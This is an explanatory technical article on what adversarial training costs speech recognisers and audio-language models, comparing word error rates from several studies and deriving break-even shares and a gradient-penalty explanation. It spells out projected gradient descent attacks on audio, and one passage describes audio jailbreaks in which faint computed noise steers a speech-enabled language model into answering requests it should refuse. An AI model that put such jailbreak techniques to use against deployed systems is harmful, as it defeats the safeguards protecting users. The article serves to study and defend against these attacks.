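# What adversarial training costs a speech encoder in transcription, audio understanding and compute

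## Speech encoders, adversarial training and how to count its costs

A speech encoder is the part of a speech model that turns a waveform or spectrogram into a sequence of vectors, or lists of numbers, that the rest of the model uses. Speech recognisers, which turn speech into text, contain one, as do audio-language models, which take audio as input and answer in text or speech. Anyone who has the weights of either kind of model can compute noise that a listener barely notices but that ruins the model's output. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and adjusts it each time towards the right answer.

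Adversarial training usually makes a speech recogniser produce more errors on ordinary speech. The encoder may also lose information about the speaker or the surroundings, and training takes several times as much compute. How large each of these effects looks depends a good deal on how one measures it, and above all on which model one compares with.

### What the encoder does

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper, the OpenAI speech recogniser whose encoder many later systems have reused. Whisper takes audio in 30-second segments, sampled 16,000 times a second. A fixed calculation turns each segment into a spectrogram, which gives the energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. The encoder's two convolution layers halve the time resolution, leaving one vector for every 20 milliseconds, or 1,500 for a full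 segment, and its Transformer blocks then mix information from the whole segment into each vector. A text decoder with the same width and number of blocks produces the transcript one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using the encoder's vectors and the tokens it has already produced.

The other common design is *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). Its convolutions work directly on the raw waveform, again producing a vector about every 20 milliseconds, and pass these vectors to a Transformer. The encoder first learns from speech without transcripts. Training hides roughly half of the time steps, and the model has to distinguish the true content of each hidden step from 100 decoys taken from the same recording. To make a recogniser, the developer adds a single output layer that turns each vector into probabilities over characters, and fine-tunes with the connectionist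 temporal classification (CTC) loss. A CTC model makes one prediction per audio frame, which may be a blank. Merging repeated characters and then dropping the blanks gives the text.

The difference matters because most measurements of adversarial training are of whole recognisers. The encoder makes up nearly all of a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser. For English, the output layer has about 30,000 weights, while the large model has 317 million parameters. The recogniser's error rate therefore mostly reflects the encoder, provided no separate language model corrects the text afterwards. Whisper's error rate is harder to interpret because a rise could come from either the encoder or the decoder. The medium version has 24 blocks in each and 769 million parameters in total.

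In an audio-language model, a large language model replaces the decoder. *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (StepFun-Audio Team, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an encoder with frozen weights produces the vectors, a small adapter maps them into the language model's vector space, and the language model processes them in one sequence with text tokens. *Audio Flamingo Next* (2026), an open model for speech, sound and music, has a Whisper-based encoder, a two-layer adapter and a language model with 7 billion parameters. The adapter in *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026), a study of how acoustic information disappears inside such models, has about 18 million parameters, 0.45% as many as the language model it feeds.

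Encoders vary more. *AdaLoop* (2026) tests an add-on reasoning module on three open models with different encoders. One is Whisper-based, one is self-supervised (pretrained without transcripts, like wav2vec 2.0), and one is a conformer, which interleaves convolution with Transformer attention. In a model with a single encoder of any type, the language model receives the encoder's vectors instead of the waveform. If a perturbation corrupts those vectors, it corrupts the language model's input, and if training has removed the tone of voice from them, no later component can recover it.

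### Word error rate

The standard measure of transcription is the word error rate (WER). A program aligns the recogniser's output with a reference transcript, using as few edits as possible, and counts substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). With N words in the reference,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose a speaker says the ten words "please turn off the kitchen lights before you go out", and the recogniser returns "please turn of the kitchen light before you out". Two words are wrong and one is missing, so the WER is 3/10, or 30%. An extra "well" at the start would count as an insertion and raise the WER to 40%.

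WER can exceed 100% because it doesn't cap insertions. If a recogniser transcribes a ten-word sentence as "thanks for watching" five times, it makes ten substitutions and five insertions, for a WER of 150%. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) attacked both encoder-decoder and CTC recognisers and recorded a WER of 164.2% for Whisper-medium on Arabic. Whisper's decoder uses its own previous tokens as input, so when an attack corrupts the encoder's vectors, the decoder can repeat itself or produce fluent text unrelated to the recording. In one of their Portuguese examples, a sentence about a late train becomes a subtitle credit and a thank-you to viewers. A CTC model can't keep generating text indefinitely, since the number of audio frames limits its output, but it can break words into pieces. In their Polish example, three words become five wrong fragments, for a WER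 of 167%.

WER also counts harmless differences as errors, such as writing "do not" where the reference has "don't". Radford and colleagues found that standardising the text before scoring cut WER by up to half on several datasets. They note that the problem is worst for models that have never seen a dataset's own transcripts. This will matter for the choice of baseline.

### Perturbations and their budgets

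An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, computed to make the model fail. The perturbation budget limits its size. Researchers on speech often state the budget as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech divided by the power of the noise, in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

A higher value means fainter noise. Each 10 dB increase divides the noise power by ten. Amplitude is proportional to the square root of power, so it shrinks more slowly.

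| SNR | Noise power relative to speech | Noise amplitude relative to speech |
|---|---|---|
| 50 dB | 1/100,000 | 1/316 |
| 37 dB | 1/5,000 | 1/71 |
| 27 dB | 1/500 | 1/22 |
| 22 dB | 1/158 | 1/13 |
| 17 dB | 1/50 | 1/7 |

Nafez and colleagues test their models mainly at 27 dB and train them at 22 dB, where the noise has about three times the power. At 27 dB, they cap each sample of the noise at 1/22 of the speech's root-mean-square amplitude, which guarantees that the noise as a whole stays within the limit. On Polish recordings, noise at this level barely reduced intelligibility (0.97, where the maximum is 1) but lowered a standard quality score to 3.0, where the maximum is about 4.5. They call such noise nearly imperceptible, which seems a little generous, since they also say a faint hiss may be audible in the pauses.

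Other work gives the budget only as a maximum amplitude. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026), for example, uses limits from 0.0001 to 0.02 on recordings scaled so that the loudest point equals 1. Converting these limits to SNRs in decibels requires knowing how loud the rest of the recording is. For speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, they would run from 60 dB down to 14 dB. The same limits give lower SNRs for quieter speech, so attacks in two papers with the same amplitude limit may differ considerably in strength.

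### The attack and the training

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to find a perturbation. It needs the recording $x$, the correct transcript $y$, a budget $\epsilon$ and a step size $\alpha$, and it goes like this:

1. Run the recording through the model and compute the loss, a number that grows as the correct transcript becomes less probable.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the recording, leaving the weights alone. For each sample of the waveform, the gradient tells whether a nudge up or a nudge down would raise the loss.
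3. Move every sample by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises it.
4. Pull back to the limit any sample that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. This is the projection.
5. Start again from the altered recording, for a set number of rounds.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the projection:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

For training, Nafez and colleagues run the attack for ten rounds, with a step size of a quarter of the budget. A sample that keeps moving in the same direction therefore reaches its limit in the fourth round, leaving six for refinement. Their test attack runs for fifty rounds and halves the step size when progress stalls. Both versions carry over momentum from earlier rounds to steady the direction.

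A little adversarial noise can do a lot of damage because, to a first approximation, the effects of many tiny changes add up. A ten-second clip contains 160,000 samples. Changing any one of them slightly does almost nothing, but PGD picks the harmful direction for each. Random noise of equal power pushes about half the samples in the opposite direction, so most of its effect cancels. On Polish, the 27 dB attack raised the released Whisper-medium's WER from 15.3% to 118.1%.

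In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the attack with full access to the target model's weights. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes it on one model, usually a public one, and then plays the resulting audio to another. Publishing a model's weights lets any attacker use a white-box attack, so developers who keep their weights private need to worry mostly about transferred attacks.

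Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. With $\theta$ for the model's weights, $f_\theta$ for the model and $\delta$ for the perturbation, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) \Big]$$

The inner maximization finds the perturbation within the budget that most increases the loss on a recording, as an attacker would. The developer then chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the training data. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a few rounds of PGD. They have to compute the perturbations afresh at each training step because the weights keep changing. Ten rounds add ten forward and backward passes through the network before each update. Standard adversarial fine-tuning applies this procedure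 to a pretrained model, computing the attacks on the model's current weights. The formula contains no term for clean speech, but in practice Nafez and colleagues train on both the clean and the perturbed recordings.

An audio jailbreak is a recording that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. In *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025) made such recordings by using PGD to add faint noise (SNR above 50 dB) that steered the model towards a compliant answer. They adapted adversarial training to audio-language models because it was already the standard defence against perturbations in other fields. However, in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) name resource-intensive fine-tuning as a limit on training-based defences in general.

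### What to count, and against what

The first measure is transcription accuracy, on clean speech and on speech with ordinary noise such as background chatter or telephone compression. The two need separate measurements because adversarial training, which uses worst-case noise, might improve transcription of noisy speech but worsen it on clean recordings.

WER does not measure the loss of non-verbal understanding. The StepFun-Audio Team argues that one reason to give a language model audio is that a transcript omits emotion and other cues in the voice. An encoder could preserve every word and lose those cues, since adversarial fine-tuning with a transcription loss directly rewards preserving only the words. The encoder may also capture little non-verbal information to begin with. *ALARM* (2026), an audio-language model, combines four encoders because earlier systems mostly relied on Whisper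 alone, whose training for transcription leaves its vectors less suited to music and general sound.

Then there is compute, in hours of processor time and in memory.

All of these results depend on the baseline. As OpenAI released it, Whisper-medium has a WER of 15.3% on clean Polish speech from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteer recordings. Nafez and colleagues measured a WER of 12.9% after standard adversarial fine-tuning on about 30 hours of that speech. By this comparison, the defence improves transcription, lowering WER by 2.4 points.

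But training on 30 hours of Polish would have lowered the WER even without attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the same pretrained model on the same data without perturbations, lowers it by 5.7 points to 9.6%. Adversarial fine-tuning achieves less than half of that improvement, and its WER is 3.3 points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning, or about a third more errors. The clean cost of adversarial training is this difference between the WER on unattacked speech after adversarial training and the WER after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

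Adversarial training does benefit a developer who would otherwise ship the released model, but ordinary fine-tuning would have given a larger gain for a fraction of the compute. The released model is also a poor baseline because, as Radford and colleagues explain, some of its errors may only reflect unfamiliarity with Common Voice's transcription style. Comparing the two fine-tuned models should remove most of that effect, since both have had the same chance to learn the style.

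It would also be fair to compare the two models at equal compute instead of equal data. The ordinary model could then train for several times as long, which might widen the gap or might just make it overfit the 30 hours of speech. Nafez and colleagues gave both models four passes over the data and tested them on about four hours of speech per language. They report no error bars, because repeating the adversarial runs would have taken too much compute. With a test set of that size, the choice of sentences is very unlikely to explain a difference of 3.3 points, but it could easily explain a difference of a few tenths.

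## Word error rates on clean and noisy speech

Nafez and colleagues tested four recognisers in three languages, and adversarial training raised the word error rate on clean speech in all twelve cases, by 0.3 to 6.6 points. The increase for Whisper-medium in Polish was 3.3 points. On speech with background voices or telephone compression, though, their adversarially trained models usually made fewer errors than the ordinary ones, and several earlier groups found that adversarial training improved recognition overall. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups trained on attacks of different strengths and compared their results with different baselines.

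### Clean speech in three languages

Two of the four recognisers, Whisper-medium and Whisper-large-v3-turbo, have about 0.8 billion parameters each. OpenAI optimised the turbo model for faster decoding. The other two, XLSR and MMS-1B (Massively Multilingual Speech), take raw waveforms and use CTC. XLSR is a version of wav2vec 2.0 with about 0.3 billion parameters that covers 53 languages. MMS-1B has about a billion parameters and covers more than 1,000 languages, with a small adapter for each.

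Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned each recogniser on about 30 hours of Common Voice speech in Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, standard adversarial fine-tuning and their own adversarial method, TransferBreaker. Both adversarial methods used the same attack settings (ten steps at 22 dB in training, fifty at 27 dB in testing). The table gives WER on clean speech in percent. Each row for a single recogniser is a mean calculated across the three languages.

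| Recogniser | As released | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard adversarial fine-tuning | TransferBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 25.3 | 15.6 | 19.0 | 17.8 |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | 22.5 | 15.7 | 17.5 | 16.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | 27.9 | 18.3 | 24.0 | 22.4 |
| MMS-1B | 22.3 | 15.9 | 20.5 | 18.5 |
| All four | 24.5 | 16.4 | 20.3 | 18.9 |

Standard adversarial fine-tuning costs 3.9 points on average, which means 24% more errors than ordinary fine-tuning. TransferBreaker costs 2.5 points, or 15% more errors.

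Standard adversarial fine-tuning raises word error rate most in the two CTC models, by 5.7 points for wav2vec 2.0 and 4.6 for MMS-1B. Both models are nearly all encoder, so most of the damage must be there. The increases for the Whisper models are smaller, at 3.4 and 1.8 points for the encoder and decoder together. This difference may not be due to the decoder, because the models also differ in pretraining and size.

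Adversarial training raises Whisper-large-v3-turbo's word error rate in Portuguese by only 0.3 points (12.6% to 12.9%), which could easily be chance. In Arabic, the same model's error rate rises by 3.9 points. A developer who tested only one language could therefore misjudge how much adversarial training hurts transcription.

Some of the variation follows the difficulty of the language. Averaged over the four models, ordinary fine-tuning gives a WER of 10.1% in Polish, 14.8% in Portuguese and 24.3% in Arabic, and standard adversarial fine-tuning adds 3.3, 3.6 and 4.7 points. The increase in points grows much more slowly than the error rate, so the relative increase is largest in Polish, at 33%, compared with 25% in Portuguese and 19% in Arabic. Three languages are too few to establish a rule, but they give no reason to expect that a very accurate recogniser would lose very little accuracy.

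The errors also become slightly more severe. Nafez and colleagues also report the character error rate, which applies the WER formula to characters instead of words. Standard adversarial fine-tuning raises it from 4.3% to 5.7%, or by about a third. It grew more than WER in relative terms, whereas it would have grown less if the extra mistakes were mostly single wrong letters.

### Attacks computed on the public model

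TransferBreaker is a defence for companies that fine-tune a public model and keep the result private. Attacks computed on the public model transfer very well to the private one because fine-tuning leaves most of the public model's weaknesses in place. On average, they raise the WER of ordinarily fine-tuned models from 16.4% to 92.6%.

More fine-tuning data barely lowers WER under attack. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0 on 1,000 hours of speech from the Polish parliament, testing them along the way. WER on clean speech kept falling, but WER under attack fell by only 4 to 5 points between 30 and 1,000 hours, to about 82%.

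Standard adversarial fine-tuning brings the average word error rate under these attacks down to 42.8%, which is a large improvement but still too high for a usable transcript. Nafez and colleagues think the method is too broad, because it trains the model to be insensitive to every perturbation within the budget, while an attacker without the private weights can only look for perturbations that hurt the public model.

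For about half of the training steps, chosen at random, TransferBreaker computes the perturbations on the public model, whose weights never change. For the others it uses a hybrid attack, in which each of the ten steps follows a weighted sum of the gradients from the public model and the model in training. The weight of the model in training grows from 5% at the first step to 50% at the last. TransferBreaker includes the hybrid attack because an attacker who knows the defence could train a lookalike of the private model and attack that instead.

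The method also works on the encoder directly. Let $h$ be the output of the encoder in training, $h_0$ the output of the public model's encoder, and $d$ the number of values in that output. The loss for one recording is

$$L(f(x), y) + 4\,L(f(x+\delta), y) + \frac{2.5}{d}\,\|h(x+\delta) - h_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The first term rewards correct transcription of the clean recording. The second rewards correct transcription of the perturbed recording and has four times the weight. The last term pulls the encoder's vectors for the perturbed recording towards the vectors the public encoder computes from the clean one. Only this last term trains the encoder without using the transcript.

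TransferBreaker lowers WER under transferred attack to 27.8%. Its clean WER is also lower than that of standard adversarial fine-tuning in eleven of the twelve comparisons, the exception being Whisper-large-v3-turbo in Polish (11.8% against 10.8%). With only 2.5 hours of Finnish and 2.3 of Vietnamese, which augmentation expanded fourfold, it raised Whisper-medium's clean WER by 1.8 and 1.4 points. WER under attack fell from 96.3% to 26.0% in Finnish and from 94.3% to 34.6% in Vietnamese.

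The comparison somewhat favours TransferBreaker. Its training attacks come from the same public model as the test attacks, which is reasonable for this attacker but gives it an advantage over the standard method. Nafez and colleagues also chose its loss weights using Polish results that also appear in their main comparison. But they tried seven other ways of computing the transferred attack on three of the recognisers, in Polish and Portuguese, and the most damaging one added only 1.4 to 3.6 points. If the attacker has the fine-tuned weights, TransferBreaker's advantage in robustness disappears.

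### Background voices and telephone compression

Very little of the bad audio a recogniser receives comes from an attacker, so Nafez and colleagues tested three of their Polish recognisers on two ordinary kinds of degradation. They mixed the recordings with babble (many people talking at once) at an SNR of 15 dB and, separately, compressed them with AMR-NB, a mobile phone codec, at 6.7 kilobits per second. They did this only for ordinary fine-tuning and TransferBreaker, not for standard adversarial fine-tuning.

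TransferBreaker had the lower WER in five of the six comparisons. To decide whether that makes up for the loss on clean speech, a developer has to know how much of the audio will be degraded. Suppose a share $p$ of the words comes from degraded audio. If the model loses $c$ points on clean speech and gains $g$ points on degraded speech, it breaks even when

$$(1-p)\,c = p\,g, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{c}{c+g}$$

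With TransferBreaker, MMS-1B's word error rate (WER) is 1.8 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on clean speech (10.7% vs. 8.9%) and 2.9 points lower on compressed telephone speech (17.2% vs. 20.1%). TransferBreaker therefore makes fewer errors in total only when more than 38% (1.8/(1.8 + 2.9)) of the words come through a compressed telephone line. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the measured WERs.

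| Recogniser and degradation | Ordinary fine-tuning | TransferBreaker | Clean cost | Gain on degraded speech | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, babble | 12.9 | 13.2 | 2.4 | −0.3 | never |
| Whisper-medium, compression | 17.8 | 15.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 52% |
| wav2vec 2.0, babble | 22.6 | 20.7 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 71% |
| wav2vec 2.0, compression | 29.1 | 25.1 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 53% |
| MMS-1B, babble | 15.6 | 14.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 55% |
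| MMS-1B, compression | 20.1 | 17.2 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 38% |

For a call centre, where every recording comes over the telephone, this is a benefit of 2 to 4 points. It isn't enough for most other uses, because in five of the six cases the developer benefits only if more than half the audio is degraded.

These break-even shares are rough. If chance shifted MMS-1B's loss on clean speech and its gain on compressed speech by 0.3 points each, in opposite directions, its break-even share could be from 32% to 45%. Whisper-medium's loss with babble may also be due to chance, but even if it were really a gain of 0.3 points, 89% of the audio would have to contain babble for the model to break even. The calculation also assumes that the degradation is as strong as in the tests. With fainter babble, the gain would probably be smaller and the break-even share higher.

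Standard adversarial fine-tuning would probably do worse than TransferBreaker here because it raises WER more on clean speech. For MMS-1B in Polish, the increase is 3.5 points. Even if the standard method matched TransferBreaker's WER on compressed speech, it would lower overall WER only if more than 55% of the speech were compressed.

With babble noise, Whisper-medium has a slightly higher WER after TransferBreaker than after ordinary fine-tuning. Babble adds only 1.2 points after TransferBreaker, compared with 3.3 after ordinary fine-tuning, but the TransferBreaker model has a much higher WER on clean speech. Nafez and colleagues emphasise the increases, which makes the defence look better than it is. Users care about how many errors the transcript contains, and a model that already makes more errors on clean speech has less room to deteriorate.

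The same formula works for attacks. Averaged over all four recognisers, standard adversarial fine-tuning raises the word error rate by 3.9 points on clean speech and lowers it by 49.8 points under transferred attack, so it breaks even when about 7% of the audio is adversarial. TransferBreaker breaks even at about 4%. Hardly any service would receive that many attacks, so either defence will almost always raise the average error rate. The case for using one has to rest on the harm that a single successful attack can do.

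### Why earlier experiments found gains

In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) aimed only to improve recognition of noisy speech and never tested their model against an attacker. They used Aurora-4, which contains recordings of *Wall Street Journal* sentences read aloud, with added noise and a change of microphone in some versions. Their baseline had already trained on a mixture of clean and noisy speech. Adding adversarial examples lowered its average WER from 11.05% to 9.49%, a relative reduction of 14%.

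| Aurora-4 test set | Baseline | With adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.21 | 3.51 |
| Noise | 6.08 | 5.84 |
| Different microphone | 6.41 | 5.79 |
| Noise and different microphone | 18.11 | 14.75 |
| Average | 11.05 | 9.49 |

Even then, adversarial training raised the word error rate on clean speech by 0.3 points, or 9% more errors. The increase barely affects the average because only 330 of the 4,620 test recordings, or one in fourteen, are clean and made with the original microphone. By the break-even formula, the method breaks even when 8% of the audio has both noise and a different microphone. If the audio has only noise, the share rises to 56%, in line with the results for today's recognisers.

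Sun and colleagues also used CHiME-4, which contains speech recorded on a tablet in buses, cafés, streets and pedestrian areas. Adversarial training lowered WER from 30.55% to 28.82% on real recordings and from 26.57% to 25.16% on simulated ones. They report no results on clean speech for this task, so we can't tell from it how adversarial training affects clean-speech WER.

Their attack was much weaker than today's. It took one step along the gradient, whereas Nafez and colleagues take ten. It altered the 40 filter-bank features the network received for each frame, without producing any audio. They also used a different kind of model, a small convolutional network that sorted frames of speech into about 2,000 classes and relied on a separate language model to form words.

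The most important difference is that Sun and colleagues chose the perturbation size by trying several on development data and keeping the one with the lowest WER. A researcher who does this is almost bound to find that adversarial training helps, because if one perturbation hurts, they will select a smaller one. Someone defending against attackers has to choose the size based on what an attacker might do, and accept any resulting increase in WER on clean speech.

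The baseline can also make adversarial training appear to lower WER. *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues, 2020) reported a WER of 16.5% on TED talks, compared with 18.3% for the baseline. Its model had five epochs of ordinary training, then five more in which each batch had a 5% chance of including an adversarial copy, again made with a one-step attack on features. Over all ten epochs, only about one batch in forty had such a copy.

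Their baseline was a different model from the ESPnet speech toolkit, with 50 million parameters instead of 14 million. They report no result for the smaller model without adversarial training, so something other than the attacks may explain its lower WER. With the same decoding settings for both models, the smaller one's WER was lower by 2.1 points on the ordinary test set, 2.6 points with faint white noise (30 dB) and 2.5 points with loud white noise (5 dB). The gain was nearly constant, whereas one would expect it to grow with the noise if adversarial training had taught the model to ignore noise. This makes it more likely that the smaller model simply suited the task better.

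*Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a proper comparison. It started from SpeechLM, a pretrained recogniser that first converts speech into a representation of phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words. Its method, WAPAT, perturbs this representation instead of the sound. WAPAT uses gradients from both the original recording and an augmented copy, such as one with added noise or a changed pitch, to find a perturbation that works for either version.

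After fine-tuning on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks, the adversarially trained model WAPAT had a word error rate (WER) of 3.32% on clean test speech, compared with 3.34% for the same model without adversarial training. On eight other collections, including meetings, earnings calls and the noisy CHiME-4 recordings, adversarial training lowered the average WER from 36.47% to 32.58%. It doesn't seem to have made transcription of clean speech any worse.

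WAPAT is better thought of as data augmentation than as a defence of the encoder. The part of the network that turns sound into phonemes stays frozen, and the perturbations enter only after it. An attacker who alters the sound would still go through this frozen part, and Qi and colleagues did not test such an attack. They also used a single attack step and compared several perturbation sizes, of which the middle one gave the best average. WAPAT doesn't worsen transcription of clean speech, but we can infer little from that about what it would take to protect an encoder.

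The term "adversarial training" has caused some confusion because it also describes methods that don't use adversarial perturbations. In *Boosting Noise Robustness of Acoustic Model via Deep Adversarial Training*, Liu, Nie and colleagues (2018) lowered WER on CHiME-4 from 30.91% to 29.29%, but their adversary was a second network trained to distinguish cleaned-up speech from originally clean speech. Because their method involves no adversarial perturbations, the result doesn't show how training on them affects WER on clean speech.

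### Whether ordinary noise would do as well

The gains on babble and telephone speech may come from training on noise of any kind, rather than from adversarial training in particular. TransferBreaker trained on clean and perturbed recordings, while the ordinary models it beat were fine-tuned without added noise. Whisper's results suggest this explanation may be right. OpenAI trained Whisper on a huge, varied collection of internet recordings, many of them noisy. Of the three recognisers, it loses the least accuracy to babble after ordinary fine-tuning, and it is the only one that TransferBreaker doesn't help with babble.

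Noise augmentation, which mixes recorded noise into the training speech, needs no gradients and adds almost nothing to the compute. In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) measured its effect on four English recognisers. They trained each on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, once without augmentation and once with background noise, echo and small speed changes. A third version, with only the speed changes, did little to improve recognition of noisy speech. The table gives WER in percent on 300 recordings.

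| Recogniser | Clean speech, no augmentation | Clean speech, augmentation | Noisy speech, no augmentation | Noisy speech, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 3.11 | 2.95 | 5.39 | 5.12 |
| Sequence-to-sequence, 5,000 word pieces | 8.18 | 8.57 | 19.52 | 11.51 |
| Sequence-to-sequence, 1,000 word pieces | 9.23 | 10.01 | 21.08 | 14.35 |
| Transformer | 9.90 | 8.51 | 19.91 | 18.85 |

For the two sequence-to-sequence models, augmentation lowers WER by 7 to 8 points on noisy speech and raises it by less than a point on clean speech. These effects would cancel out if 5% of the audio were noisy for one model and 10% for the other. The other two models improve on both clean and noisy speech. With 300 recordings, the differences on clean speech could well be due to chance, but there is no sign of an increase like the 1.8 to 4.6 points that TransferBreaker adds in Polish.

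Today's recognisers may benefit less from augmentation. The sequence-to-sequence models learned nearly everything from the 100 hours. The wav2vec 2.0 model had extensive pretraining, and augmentation lowered its WER on noisy speech by only 0.3 points, though it had little room to improve because noise raised its WER by just over 2 points. Pizzi and colleagues also tested on the same kinds of noise that they used for augmentation, whereas TransferBreaker never trained on babble or telephone compression. Adversarial training may have an advantage when the developer can't predict what will be wrong with the audio.

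Pizzi and colleagues did not train any model adversarially, but two of the earlier experiments compare the approaches directly. They give opposite answers.

As a control on Aurora-4, Sun and colleagues kept the size of each adversarial perturbation but chose its direction at random instead of from the gradient. They used a stronger baseline, trained on noisy speech to imitate a second model that was given the clean version. Random perturbations lowered its average WER from 9.70% to 9.48%, and adversarial ones lowered it to 8.50%. On clean speech, WER rose from 2.86% to 3.08% with adversarial perturbations and to 3.62% with random ones. The baseline had already trained on noisy speech, so the model must have learned something from the adversarial examples that it had not learned from ordinary noise.

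Qi and colleagues compared adversarial training on perturbed audio with WavAugment, a set of ordinary augmentations including background noise and echo. On the noisy recordings of CHiME-4, the WER was 35.65% with WavAugment and 46.10% with adversarial training. On the other seven collections, the average WERs were about equal (33.8% for WavAugment and 33.4% for adversarial training, calculated from the separate results). Almost all of WavAugment's advantage is therefore on the noisiest recordings, where adversarial training should have helped if it were a good substitute for noise. However, Qi and colleagues give few details of this adversarial baseline, and a different perturbation size might have worked better.

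The result from Qi and colleagues should probably carry more weight, because they fine-tuned a pretrained recogniser, whereas Sun and colleagues trained a small network from scratch. It also compares adversarial examples with realistic noise, which is the choice a developer faces. A developer who only wants to transcribe noisy speech better should start with noise augmentation, including telephone compression if the service handles calls. Adversarial training gave a further improvement on Aurora-4, but it is not known whether it would do so for current recognisers. No published experiment seems to compare a noise-augmented Whisper or MMS-1B with an adversarially trained one.

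However, noise augmentation cannot replace a defence against adversarial attacks. Pizzi and colleagues also tested their models with white-box attacks designed to produce a transcript of the attacker's choosing. Augmentation lowered the attacks' success rate from 88% to 74% for one of the sequence-to-sequence models, but the rate stayed at 96% or higher for the other three recognisers.

### The gap in English

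All twelve increases in WER on clean speech are for languages in which the released recognisers still make many errors. Good English recognisers have a WER of about 3% on clean LibriSpeech recordings, so an increase of even 2 points would mean two-thirds more errors. The Polish, Portuguese and Arabic results suggest that the increase in points shrinks more slowly than the error rate, so such an outcome is conceivable, but testing it would require an experiment in English.

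Adversarial training raised the clean WER of DeepSpeech, an older English recogniser, from 11.3% to 18.7%, an increase of about two-thirds. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (2021), a study of noise that stops microphones from eavesdropping, fine-tuned the model with three-step PGD attacks on half of each batch so that it could test the noise on a hardened recogniser. Fine-tuning stopped when WER under attack had fallen from 100.9% to 82.8%, so the model still got most words wrong under attack. The baseline is the model before fine-tuning, so the true increase in clean WER may be larger.

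*Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (2022) describes fine-tuning a LibriSpeech recogniser on seven-step adversarial attacks and warns that this may fit the model to attacked speech while making it less accurate on clean speech. The researchers evaluated attacks on only 100 recordings, on which the original recogniser had a WER of 4.53%. A test of that size could detect a WER increase of several percentage points but not one of a few tenths of a point.

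*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tests attacks on a current encoder, Whisper-small, after four kinds of adversarial training, using English speech from LibriSpeech. Its aim is to break these defences with a new attack, not to measure how much they raise the word error rate on clean speech. An English figure for that increase, comparable to the twelve from Common Voice, is still hard to find.

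## Why clean accuracy falls, and which training choices change it

For small perturbations, adversarial training is nearly equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on the model's sensitivity to its input. A recogniser needs that sensitivity to tell words apart, so the penalty removes some useful information along with the weaknesses an attacker exploits. Researchers disagree about how much of the resulting drop in clean accuracy a better training method could avoid. In speech, the choice of model to attack during training affects this drop more than any other setting tested so far.

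### From worst-case noise to a penalty on sensitivity

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to sample $i$ of the waveform, which tells how fast the loss rises as that sample rises. If the perturbation $\delta$ is small enough, the effects of the separate samples simply add up:

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x,y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The attacker can move each sample by at most $\epsilon$. The sum is largest when every $\delta_i$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$, and each sample then contributes $\epsilon|g_i|$. The worst-case loss is therefore

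$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,y) \approx L(x,y) + \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = L(x,y) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_1$$

Adversarial training minimises the average of the ordinary loss plus $\epsilon$ times the size of the gradient. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) gives a short proof that covers other ways of measuring the perturbation, each with a matching way of measuring the gradient.

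If the developer trains on clean recordings with weight 1 and perturbed ones with weight $\lambda$, the penalty has a weight of $\epsilon\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ relative to the ordinary loss. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) works out the case of an equal mixture ($\lambda = 1$), where the weight is $\epsilon/2$.

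Random noise adds no such penalty, because its first-order effects average out to zero. If all 160,000 samples in a ten-second clip have gradients of the same size, adversarial noise raises the loss by about 400 times (the square root of 160,000) as much as random noise of equal power typically changes it. This may be why noise augmentation does so little harm to accuracy on clean speech.

The penalty applies to sensitivity in every direction. "Cap" and "cat" may differ only in a short, quiet burst at the end, and a recogniser has to respond to that burst to get the word right. The penalty weights this response the same as a response to meaningless hiss. Training can lower the total loss by giving up some of the useful response, and the model then makes more mistakes on clean speech.

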